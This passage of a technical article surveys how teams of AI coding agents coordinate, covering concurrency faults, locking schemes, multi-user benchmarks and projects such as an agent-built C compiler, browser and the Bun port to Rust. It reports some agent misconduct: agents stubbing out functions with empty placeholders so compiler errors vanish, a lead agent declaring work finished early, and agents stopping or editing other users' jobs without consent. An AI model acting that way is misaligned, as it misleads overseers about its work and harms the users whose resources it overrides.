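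In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions before the start and gave each chain to one agent. In the second, the agents chose functions themselves and could message each other. The self-organising teams had three kinds of problem that the others didn't have:

- Several agents edited the same file at the same time and silently overwrote each other.
- An agent replaced a file that a teammate had written in an earlier round.
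- An agent tried to write a function before a teammate had written the one it depended on.

The researchers show the frequency of each kind only in a chart. They call the number of simultaneous edits "substantial" and the number of rewrites "significant". They report a median of 19 failed tests in self-organising teams and 4 in teams with assigned functions. The self-organising teams worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, and the teams with assigned functions worked at 1.36 times.

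Agents ran the tests while they were still working, so these 19 failures don't correspond to 19 faults in the finished program. Each test run covered all 20 functions, and some tests probably failed because nobody had written the function yet. However, the researchers repeated experimental runs that exceeded the limit on rounds. All 91 retries were in the self-organising condition, so the comparison leaves out some of that condition's worst runs.

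The self-organising teams could claim tasks, and the software locked each file while an agent was changing it, but these measures did not prevent every conflict. In the first round of one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same function for formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. They could not see each other's claims because the agents in a round wrote their replies at the same time. A lock makes such agents save one after another, but the last version still replaces the earlier ones.

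### Five ways to keep agents apart

The table compares five mechanisms, assuming that each works as intended.

| Mechanism | Stale read | Lost update | Write skew | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the files in advance | Possible | Prevented | Possible | Someone has to predict who will change what |
| Separate copies, merged later | Possible | Merged or reported | Possible | Merging |
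| Task claims | Possible | Prevented if each task has its own files | Possible | A short wait |
| Locks on everything read or written | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Waiting and deadlocks |
| Checking at the end whether anything read has changed | Detected | Detected | Detected | Repeated work |

The coordinator can divide the files by telling each agent which ones it may change. This takes little effort and prevents lost updates, but agents still read each other's files. The canary agents kept to separate services, and the budget agents kept to separate lines. Fixed assignments also make a team wait for its slowest member. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that the slowest agent in each round took a median of 2.6 seconds longer than the average with assigned functions, and 1.4 seconds longer when agents could pick up whatever was left.

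**Separate copies.** An agent working in its own copy of the records never sees another agent's half-finished changes. Yang and colleagues cite CAID, a coding system that works this way and tests the changes as it merges them. It scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% for agents that shared one workspace and 57.2% for a single agent. But an agent in a separate copy doesn't see the others' finished changes either, and the merge doesn't check what the agent read. Many live systems, such as a production database or a running cluster, can't be copied and merged.

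**Task claims.** An agent writes its name next to a task before starting, and the others skip that task. The agent must then check that its claim succeeded, as the Gemini run shows. Claims prevent two agents from doing the same task, but the agents can still do different tasks that affect each other.

**Locks.** Before reading a record, an agent takes a shared lock, which lets others read the record but not change it. Before changing a record, it takes an exclusive lock, which stops others from reading or changing it. It holds all its locks until it finishes. In the budget example, both agents start with shared locks on both lines. A can't change the venue line until B releases its lock on that line, and B can't change the catering line until A releases its lock there, so the two are deadlocked. The system has to stop one agent, undo its work and let it start again after the other has finished.

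A lock must also cover records that don't exist yet to prevent the canary fault. Agent A had read the list of services, so its lock has to stop agent B from adding a service.

**Checking at the end.** Agents work without locks and keep their changes private. When A finishes, the system confirms that nothing A read has changed and publishes the venue booking. When B finishes, the system finds that the venue line has changed since B read it and discards B's work. B starts again and sees that only 40 is left.

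This check works only if the system has a complete list of what an agent has read. Lyu and colleagues cite S-Bus, which reconstructs reads from network traffic. In S-Bus's own test on software tasks, 74% of the agents' reads didn't appear in that traffic.

### Text that converges and code that doesn't

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) combines claims with a shared document that needs no locks. The document uses a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure that lets several people type at once in online editors. Each edit carries an identifier that fixes its place relative to the others, so copies that have received the same edits contain the same text, even if the edits arrived in a different order.

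One agent writes an outline of a program with placeholders, and up to five others fill them in. To claim a placeholder, an agent writes its name in a shared table, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If two agents wrote at nearly the same time, the software keeps one name by a fixed rule, and the agent whose name is gone moves on. Pugachev presents a proof that at most one agent can succeed, but it assumes that edits arrive within the wait. He reports a median delay of 50 milliseconds, with 5% of edits taking more than 200, so two agents could occasionally both treat the same placeholder as theirs.

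The experiment consisted of 600 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six small web programs, with agents working in parallel in half of the runs and in sequence in the other half. The copies always ended up identical, but identical copies can still contain errors. For example, if two agents each declare a variable with the same name, every copy will contain both declarations.

After manually inspecting 60 runs, Pugachev gives a preliminary estimate that 5 to 10% of runs had semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types. This doesn't fit his rates for individual tasks, which are 20% for simple ones and 80% for complex ones, because any average of those would be at least 20%. The experiment shows that such conflicts remain when the text converges, but not how common they are.

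Working in parallel didn't reliably save time. The change ranged from 21% less time for a tic-tac-toe game to 39% more for a program that animates algorithms, for which the parallel agents wrote almost three times as much code. A language model rated the parallel programs 25% higher for performance but 8% lower for code quality. In five of the six tasks, the parallel programs had fewer type errors relative to their length.

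### Why long jobs make locks and restarts expensive

Locks and restarts are practical in databases because a typical transaction takes milliseconds. An agent may take minutes between reading a record and changing it, and a lock held that long would block all other work on the record.

Restarts become more expensive in two ways, because a longer job is more likely to fail the final check and loses more work when it does. Suppose other agents change something that a given agent has read once every 30 minutes on average, at random times. The chance that a job of T minutes finishes without such a change is

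e^(−T/30)

and the average number of attempts it needs is e^(T/30). A database transaction of 10 milliseconds would have to restart about once in 180,000 times. A 20-minute job fails the check almost half the time and needs about two attempts on average. A one-hour job needs more than seven.

Agents also tend to read far more than they use. They search whole repositories and list every service in a cluster, so they hold more locks, and more changes by others count as conflicts. Many of these changes don't matter. If one agent adds a line to a log file that another has read, the second agent's work is usually still correct, but an ordinary check counts the change as a conflict.

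### Letting the agent repair its own work

CoAgent, built by Lyu and colleagues, relies on an agent's ability to judge whether a conflict matters, which a database transaction can't do. When something an agent has read changes, CoAgent notifies the agent, which then decides whether the change matters and corrects only the actions that depended on what changed.

If every agent is sent every change, the agents could keep reacting to each other forever. Suppose x and y are both 8. One agent has to set x to half of y, and the other has to set y to half of x. The first sets x to 4. The second learns of this and sets y to 2, so the first sets x to 1, and so on. If the first agent had finished before the second started, they would have stopped at x = 4 and y = 2.

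CoAgent therefore ranks the agents before they start, and the result must be one they could have reached by working in that order:

1. When an agent reads a record, it sees changes by agents ranked before it but not by those ranked after it.
2. Changes take effect immediately, but each comes with a prepared way to undo it. If changes to a record arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent can undo the later-ranked ones and apply them again in the right order.
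3. When an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later one. Notifications never go the other way.

In the budget example, suppose A ranks first. When A books the venue, CoAgent tells B that 60 is spent, and B has to cancel its catering or find catering that costs at most 40. CoAgent doesn't tell A about B's booking. The two bookings may briefly add up to 120, so this method needs changes to be reversible. CoAgent holds back irreversible actions, such as payments and emails to customers, until all earlier-ranked agents have finished.

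In the canary case, CoAgent notified B of the repair to `geo` as soon as A made it. B read the version again, corrected that one setting on the canary and kept the rest of its work. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other, 53.1 with locks and 63.7 with a check at the end.

Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks, ten times each, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended in a state that the agents could have reached by working one after the other. With locks, the agents were only 1.04 times as fast as in sequence, because they deadlocked 0.81 times per trial. With a check at the end, they restarted 0.95 times per trial, took longer than in sequence and used 1.83 times as many tokens. With CoAgent, they were 1.4 times as fast as in sequence and used 1.15 times as many tokens. CoAgent's results were correct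 about 5% less often, because in five of the 100 trials an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered.

The researchers designed each pair to conflict, so these figures don't measure how often agents conflict in ordinary work. They also tested only two agents at a time. With more agents, each change could trigger more notifications, and later-ranked agents would have to keep revising their work.

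CoAgent also requires every action to go through a tool that declares what it reads and changes. Agents usually work through a command line, which declares neither. Lyu and colleagues had a second agent build such tools as needed, and it made 25 over 71 tasks on a Kubernetes cluster. The agent with these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for one with an ordinary command line. This is evidence that the tools are practical and even helpful, but the comparison didn't test how well agents coordinate.

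### When each agent has its own user

Agents that share a resource may also work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios, 74 of which make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. In each scenario, the users' requests compete for something limited, such as a budget or a calendar.

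In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone completed jobs worth 64% of the best possible total. Teams of agents reached 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Many agents did nothing, and it was less usual for a team to fail because all its agents spent the budget at once. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, though the affected users would probably have objected. Adding a leader and telling it to rank jobs by value made teams of four and eight do better than the single agent, so part of the problem was that no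 one set priorities.

Late messages mattered more in another set of scenarios, where personal assistants placed a shared food order or booked a trip. One user in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single Opus 5 agent fulfilled it in 88% of runs, compared with 44% for a team of Opus 5 agents. For Sonnet 5, a single agent fulfilled it in 75% of runs and a team in 37%. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message was in its context in only 47 to 67% of cases. Agents fulfilled the request 56 to 68% of the time when the message was in their context and 19 to 36% of the time when it wasn't.

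Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed team runs with different rules for placing the order. The table shows the share of reruns that fulfilled the request.

| Rule | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| An agent can't place the order while it has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, with notes on each item and confirmation from each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

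Many runs succeeded the second time without any change, because the agents' behaviour varies from run to run. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the share that succeeded by a further 28 to 32 percentage points. This rule works much like a check at the end, but it wastes less work because the agent reads the message and corrects the order instead of discarding everything.

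Written rules helped less reliably. Teams fulfilled more requests when every agent had instructions not to change another user's items without permission, but agents still made more than 90% of the harmful edits to other users' items before the owner's agent had sent any message.

Agents failed in a different way at a clinic where each patient had an agent and urgent patients needed an appointment that day although the calendar was full. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient and rebooked the displaced one in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for a single agent. Missing information explains only some of the failures, because for 80% of the patients the teams failed, at least one agent knew all the relevant facts by the end. Often that agent had booked the patient for a later day.

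The team's success rate across all clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when its agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, use information from relatives' calls and book before ending a call. The single agent succeeded 84.3% of the time, but it did not receive these extra instructions.

### What locks can't fix

Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that share something they can change. Within that scope, they argue that better models won't be enough, because conflicts become almost certain as teams grow. The number of pairs in a team of n agents is n(n − 1)/2. If each pair conflicts with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one conflict is

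1 − (1 − q)^(n(n − 1)/2)

If each pair of agents independently has a 2% chance of conflicting, the chance of at least one conflict is 18% with five agents and 98% with twenty. But not every conflict causes a failure. CoAgent works only because models can usually identify which conflicts matter, so better models should improve its results, even if they can't replace it.

Yang and colleagues probably overstate how many failures are concurrency problems. They attribute 67.1% of the failures in Silo-Bench to concurrency by adding the share in which agents answered too early to the share in which agents disagreed, although both problems often occurred in the same run. They also count every failure in MAST's category of misalignment between agents, 36.9% of the total, as a stale read or inconsistent state. That category includes agents misunderstanding or ignoring each other, which can happen even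 when they take turns.

A serialisable system produces only results that the agents could have reached by taking turns, so making them take turns is a useful test. In ParallACT, Opus 4.8 agents were less successful on competing requests when they worked in parallel. Taking turns recovered most of that loss, but some agents still overwrote the previous agent's work.

Lyu and colleagues make the same distinction in their assumptions. Their guarantee applies only if each agent would succeed alone and the tasks are compatible in every order. If the tasks aren't compatible, the specification is at fault. A lock also can't make an agent keep its promises, and some agents in CooperBench broke theirs.

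In the budget example, the agents can overspend even if the system is serialisable, because they may interpret the budget differently. Suppose the budget of 100 is meant to include tax. Agent A understands this and books a venue for 60 in total. Agent B reads that 60 is spent, assumes that the budget excludes tax, and orders catering for 40 plus 20% tax. The catering costs 48, which brings the total to 108. B read the latest figures and the agents worked in turn, so neither a lock nor a final check would detect a conflict. To prevent the error, someone has to tell both agents whether the budget includes tax.

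## Compilers, browsers and games built by many agents at once

In ParallACT and CooperBench, two agents often failed to add two features to the same code. Yet in 2026, groups of dozens or hundreds of agents each spent days writing a single program, and some of those programs work. It isn't obvious how these projects could succeed if parallel agents need shared context. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell coding agents, though outsiders have tried some of the programs.

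### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler for the language C from scratch. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. They produced about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the operating system Linux for three types of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom.

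No coordinator divided the work, and the agents could not message each other. Each agent worked in its own copy of the repository. To claim a task, it added a text file named after the task to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same one, Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, published the result and deleted its claim. Textual conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them. Each new session started with an empty context, so Carlini told the agents to keep notes on the project's status in the repository.

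The tests replaced much of a coordinator's work. For most of the project, many tests failed for unrelated reasons, so each agent could pick a different one. A failing test defined a small task, and the agent could tell it had finished when the test passed. Because all the agents worked towards the same tests, the tests were also a shared check on their work. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because a faulty test would lead agents to solve the wrong problem.

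Running all the tests took too long, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, which let it notice when its own change broke something. Different agents got different samples, so together they still covered everything.

This arrangement did not prevent every fault. The agents often wrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the program. Tests didn't catch the duplicates because both copies worked, so Carlini gave one agent the job of finding and combining them. Near the end, agents also began to break old features whenever they added new ones. Carlini then had the system test every change automatically and enforced the results more strictly.

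### One task for sixteen agents

Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program with it. Then they turned to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and stopped making progress because compiling it was a single task. Every agent ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the other agents' fixes, so running 16 of them didn't help.

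Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler he could trust. A compiler translates the kernel's source files one at a time, so two compilers can share the job. His new test compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled those files correctly. If it didn't, the agent switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. If one file in 1,000 causes a failure, an agent can find it in about ten attempts by halving the number of possible files each time.

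Because the selections differed, the agents now hit different faults and could fix them in parallel. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents* lecture slides describe this as turning one shared failure into many separate ones. The slides add that a broad assignment such as "fix the compiler" doesn't divide the work, because every worker starts with the same failure.

Testing files separately still missed some faults. Carlini had to look for pairs of files that worked when the new compiler translated either one, but failed when it translated both. Suppose that files 2 and 7 out of eight are such a pair. Files 1 to 4 work by themselves and so do files 5 to 8, so halving finds nothing. A method called delta debugging can find the pair by starting with all eight and handing a few files at a time back to GCC:

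1. Handing back files 3 and 4 makes no difference, and neither does handing back 5 and 6, so none of these four is needed for the failure.
2. Handing back 1 and 2 makes the kernel work, as does handing back 7 and 8, so each of these groups contains a file that matters.
3. Handing back files 1, 2, 7 and 8 one at a time shows that only 2 and 7 matter.

This works only because the agents can test the whole kernel. As with the price cache, checking either part alone would have found nothing.

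The compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and it can't compile every project. Its programs run more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC doesn't optimise them. When Carlini tried to fix such problems, new changes frequently broke existing features. Still, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

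AI Engineer's *Multi-agent systems* points out that Carlini's report is not a controlled study of how much faster 16 agents are, because he didn't have a single agent attempt the same project with the same budget. The report does show that adding agents didn't help with the kernel until he changed the task.

### Cursor's browser and the schemes that failed

Cursor, which sells a code editor with agents, tried using a larger team of agents to build a web browser. Its first scheme resembled Carlini's but did much worse. Agents with equal roles claimed tasks in a shared file, using a lock to prevent simultaneous changes, as Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the later designs in more detail.

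| Scheme | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Equal agents, one shared file with a lock | Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it; 20 agents did the work of one to three |
| The same without a lock; a write fails if the file has changed | Agents chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems |
| A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge, in repeated cycles | Each cycle waited for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change in time |
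| One lead agent that planned, delegated, reviewed and merged | It had too many duties, started too few workers and declared the job finished early |

The second scheme stopped agents from overwriting the shared file, but it still failed. When agents avoid both conflict and difficult work, each change can be fine while the project makes no progress.

In the final design, a planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It divides the project into tasks and can hand a large area to another planner, which divides it further. Each worker takes one task, works in its own copy of the repository and has no information about the rest of the system. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a report covering its work, concerns, discoveries and any departures from the plan. Workers still can't see each other's decisions, but the planner can use one worker's discovery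 when it writes the next task.

Lin also removed two checks. An agent had reviewed and merged all the work, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it. A rule had also required the program to be free of errors before every commit (a saved set of changes), so a single typing mistake could stop everyone, and many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Without the rule, workers could carry on and leave the mistake to someone else. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits an hour. Over nearly a week, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code.

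### "Kind of works"

Outsiders soon found that the published browser didn't compile. The blogger embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, reported 34 compiler errors and could not find a commit that compiled cleanly among the last 100. Recent pull requests had been merged even though their automatic checks failed.

Lin says that the error rate stayed small and constant. Both can be true, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 1% of the 1,000 commits an hour break the program, and each break lasts 12 minutes on average. There are then

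10 per hour × 0.2 hours = 2

breaks at a typical moment. If they occur independently, the program compiles only e⁻² ≈ 14% of the time. If each break lasts an hour, the figure is below 0.01%. While a program doesn't compile, nobody can run it to test how its parts behave together, so accepting small errors can hide larger ones. Lin's answer is to have an agent regularly take a copy of the code and repair it before release. The version that Cursor published had apparently not gone through such a repair.

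*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) reports that the build problems were gone a few days later and Willison got the browser to run. Pages were readable and looked mostly correct, but a huge plus sign floated near Google's search button. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had claimed only that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

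The critic then directed a single agent to build a browser. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent needed three days and 20,000 lines of code to display web pages, compared with about 1.6 million lines from Cursor's agents. The comparison is informal, since a person steered the single agent and the larger browser may support much more of the web. But it shows that lines of code are a poor measure of what the larger team achieved.

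Some of the browser's faults came from the instructions, which every worker's task depended on. Lin had asked for a browser "from scratch", but the agents used existing libraries for parts they could have written. Listing the forbidden libraries in the instructions for a later run solved the problem. The instructions to implement the web standards were vague, so agents put a lot of work into rarely used features. Lin also hadn't said that the browser had to be reasonably fast, and agents considered speed only after he added explicit instructions and time limits.

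### Porting a program that already worked

The developers of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had a much more precise target: the new version had to behave like the original. In May 2026, about 64 agents at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project, which took 11 days. The agents used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

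Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents then recorded how long the memory for every field in the program's data structures must remain available, which Rust often requires a programmer to state. All the workers could read both documents, which settled many choices they would otherwise have made separately. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

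The agents still collided within two minutes. Several shared one working folder, and one of them ran a Git command that sets aside all unfinished changes, including everyone else's. Another ran a command that brings such changes back, and then one that discards them. The disk was too small to give each agent its own copy of the code, so Sumner divided the agents among four copies and prohibited any Git command that did more than commit a specific file. This instruction was enough to control the agents' use of Git, but not tests that could use up the machine's memory, so he had the operating system limit those tests.

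The first complete translation didn't compile. After the agents had reorganised it, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which served the same purpose as the failing tests in Carlini's project. A program grouped the errors by package and file and gave each agent different ones to fix. This check could also be misleading, because some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which compile but don't work. Two reviewing agents examined each change without seeing the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The placeholders stopped within a few hours.

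The main check the agents shared was Bun's existing test suite. The tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked with both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first full automatic run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He says the agents did not skip or delete any tests.

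Even so, 19 known faults got through. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line added a file to a list and checked the result in the same step. The whole line always ran in Zig, but Rust leaves the equivalent check, and any step inside it, out of the version that users receive, so the file was added only in the test version. In another case, an agent set a limit to 64 and noted that a later phase would supply the right number, but evidently none did. This lowered the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

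Sumner reports that the team has fixed all 19, and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic has shipped it in Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own installation. The work used tokens worth about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates three engineers would have needed a year. He watched the agents for most of the 11 days and corrected their instructions when something went wrong, so the result doesn't show what they could have done unattended.

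### Games without a standard

In August 2026, Anthropic described groups of 10 to 80 agents that had no existing program to match. Each group had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy browser game. The agents had their own virtual machines and shared a forum and a repository.

Anthropic measured how many of their pull requests they merged and how much they worked on the same files. For the second measure, let s be the share of a file that an agent wrote itself. The agent's score is the average of 1 − s over its files, weighted by s. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores

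(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

while one that wrote a tenth of every file it touched scores 0.9.

| Models | Merged their pull requests? | Worked on shared files? |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | To some extent |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Hardly |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Yes |

With 80 agents, the two oldest models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but left most of them open. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem by keeping mostly to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged its work.

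The games were poor with every model, including Sonnet 5, which coordinated better. They ran at speeds that didn't suit human players, their interfaces were incomprehensible, and they were very hard to learn. Agents can therefore merge a high share of their changes and still produce a poor game.

Changing the instructions also made little difference. One prompt told the agents to form teams. Another specified teams such as programming, artistic direction and testing. A third appointed one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. Agents in HiddenBench and Silo-Bench had a correct answer to find, but here even the chief executive could not reliably tell whether an assignment had improved the game.

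Anthropic attributes the result to the models' poor taste. A better standard might still have fixed some of the faults. For example, an automatic test could have checked the game's speed, much as Lin's time limits did for the browser. A test for whether a game is enjoyable would be harder to write. The groups also had much less time than the compiler and Bun projects, and no person corrected them along the way, so the missing standard can't account for the whole difference.

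### Eighteen agents, one name

In an early version of the game experiment, many copies of one model made the same choice. All 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of changes in the repository) named `mvp-game-loop`. The name refers to a first basic version of the game, so many of them had probably chosen the same task too.

If the agents had needed a common name, this would have been a good start. Two agents picked at random from the 30 would both have chosen that name with a probability of

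18/30 × 17/29 ≈ 35%

without exchanging a word. As with the searches about the semiconductor shortage, the same habit does harm when agents have to divide work. Suppose ten agents each choose one of ten tasks. If they choose at random, they cover 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 different tasks on average. If each has a 60% chance of choosing the same favourite, and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, they cover only about 4.3. With task claims that work, they would cover all ten.

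Anthropic saw similar behaviour elsewhere. Several agents that could write about anything gave their first stories the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to each build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents in this group could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still failed in similar ways. In a third experiment, agents managing jobs on a limited system flooded it with automatic requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

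A shared forum might let agents agree on rules that prevent this, but Anthropic expects the forum's success to depend on the model and its instructions. A forum did seem to help when 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security holes. All had the same prompt, but they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of hole. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 holes using 27 million tokens, while separate agents with assigned areas found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were outside the code that the separate agents had been told to examine. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per discovery. The two methods had only 12 discoveries in common.

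Agents can also make different choices if they have different inputs. Carlini's agents all used the same model, but a few had special jobs, and each had its own sample of the tests and later its own selection of kernel files, which gave them different faults to find.

### Cognition's narrower case for several agents

Cognition has partly changed its view of multi-agent systems. Yan reported in April 2026 that another arrangement works in practice besides the single writer with reviewers and advisers. In this arrangement, a manager divides a large job among child agents and combines their results. He still considers unstructured groups of agents that negotiate with each other "mostly a distraction".

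The manager needed a lot of work. Models that have learned to delegate small tasks tend to give overly detailed instructions, which do harm when the manager doesn't know the code well. Lin's final design avoids some of this because its planners keep exploring the code and receive the workers' findings.

Yan attributes the large demonstrations, including the compiler and the browser, to their "simple, verifiable success criterion". He argues that most software lacks such a criterion because someone has to decide what the software should do and whether it is good.

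| Project | Agents at once | What defined a correct result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | Tests, and GCC for comparison | Builds Linux, with some help from GCC |
| Browser | Hundreds | Web standards | Runs, with visible faults |
| Bun port | About 64 | The old program and its tests | In use; 19 known faults, since fixed |
| Games | 10 to 80 | A short description | Poor |

The outcomes fit his argument, but the Linux kernel case shows that an easily checked goal isn't enough. Anyone can tell whether a kernel starts, yet the agents made no progress while that was their only test. They also needed a way to split the failure into parts that different agents could work on, which GCC provided for the kernel and the list of compiler errors provided for Bun.

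The browser fits less well, because its criterion was complex and not fully used. The web standards are long, but the agents could read them, and the repository included several. Test suites for these standards also exist, and Willison had called them the "cheat code" for building a browser with AI. But Lin doesn't report how the browser scored on any of them, and it couldn't pass one unless it compiled.

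The later port of Bun partly answers Yan's doubts about real software, because Bun is in everyday use, with over 22 million downloads a month. But porting is unusual because agents can answer almost every question about what the new program should do by checking the old one. A team adding a new feature has no such reference, and the requests in ParallACT show how easily agents then make incompatible choices.

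The projects show that agents writing code in parallel can produce a large working program even when they barely communicate. They can't show how much the standard contributed or whether the extra agents were worth their cost, because they differ in models, budgets, length and human supervision, and none repeated its job with one agent under the same conditions.

This contradicts Yan's advice less than it seems to. He wants a single writer so that one agent makes all the decisions that must fit together. In the Bun port, dozens of agents wrote at once, but the old program, the guide and the table of memory rules had already settled most of those decisions. The game builders had to make them while they worked. Appointing a chief executive settled who gave out the tasks, but not what a good game would be like.
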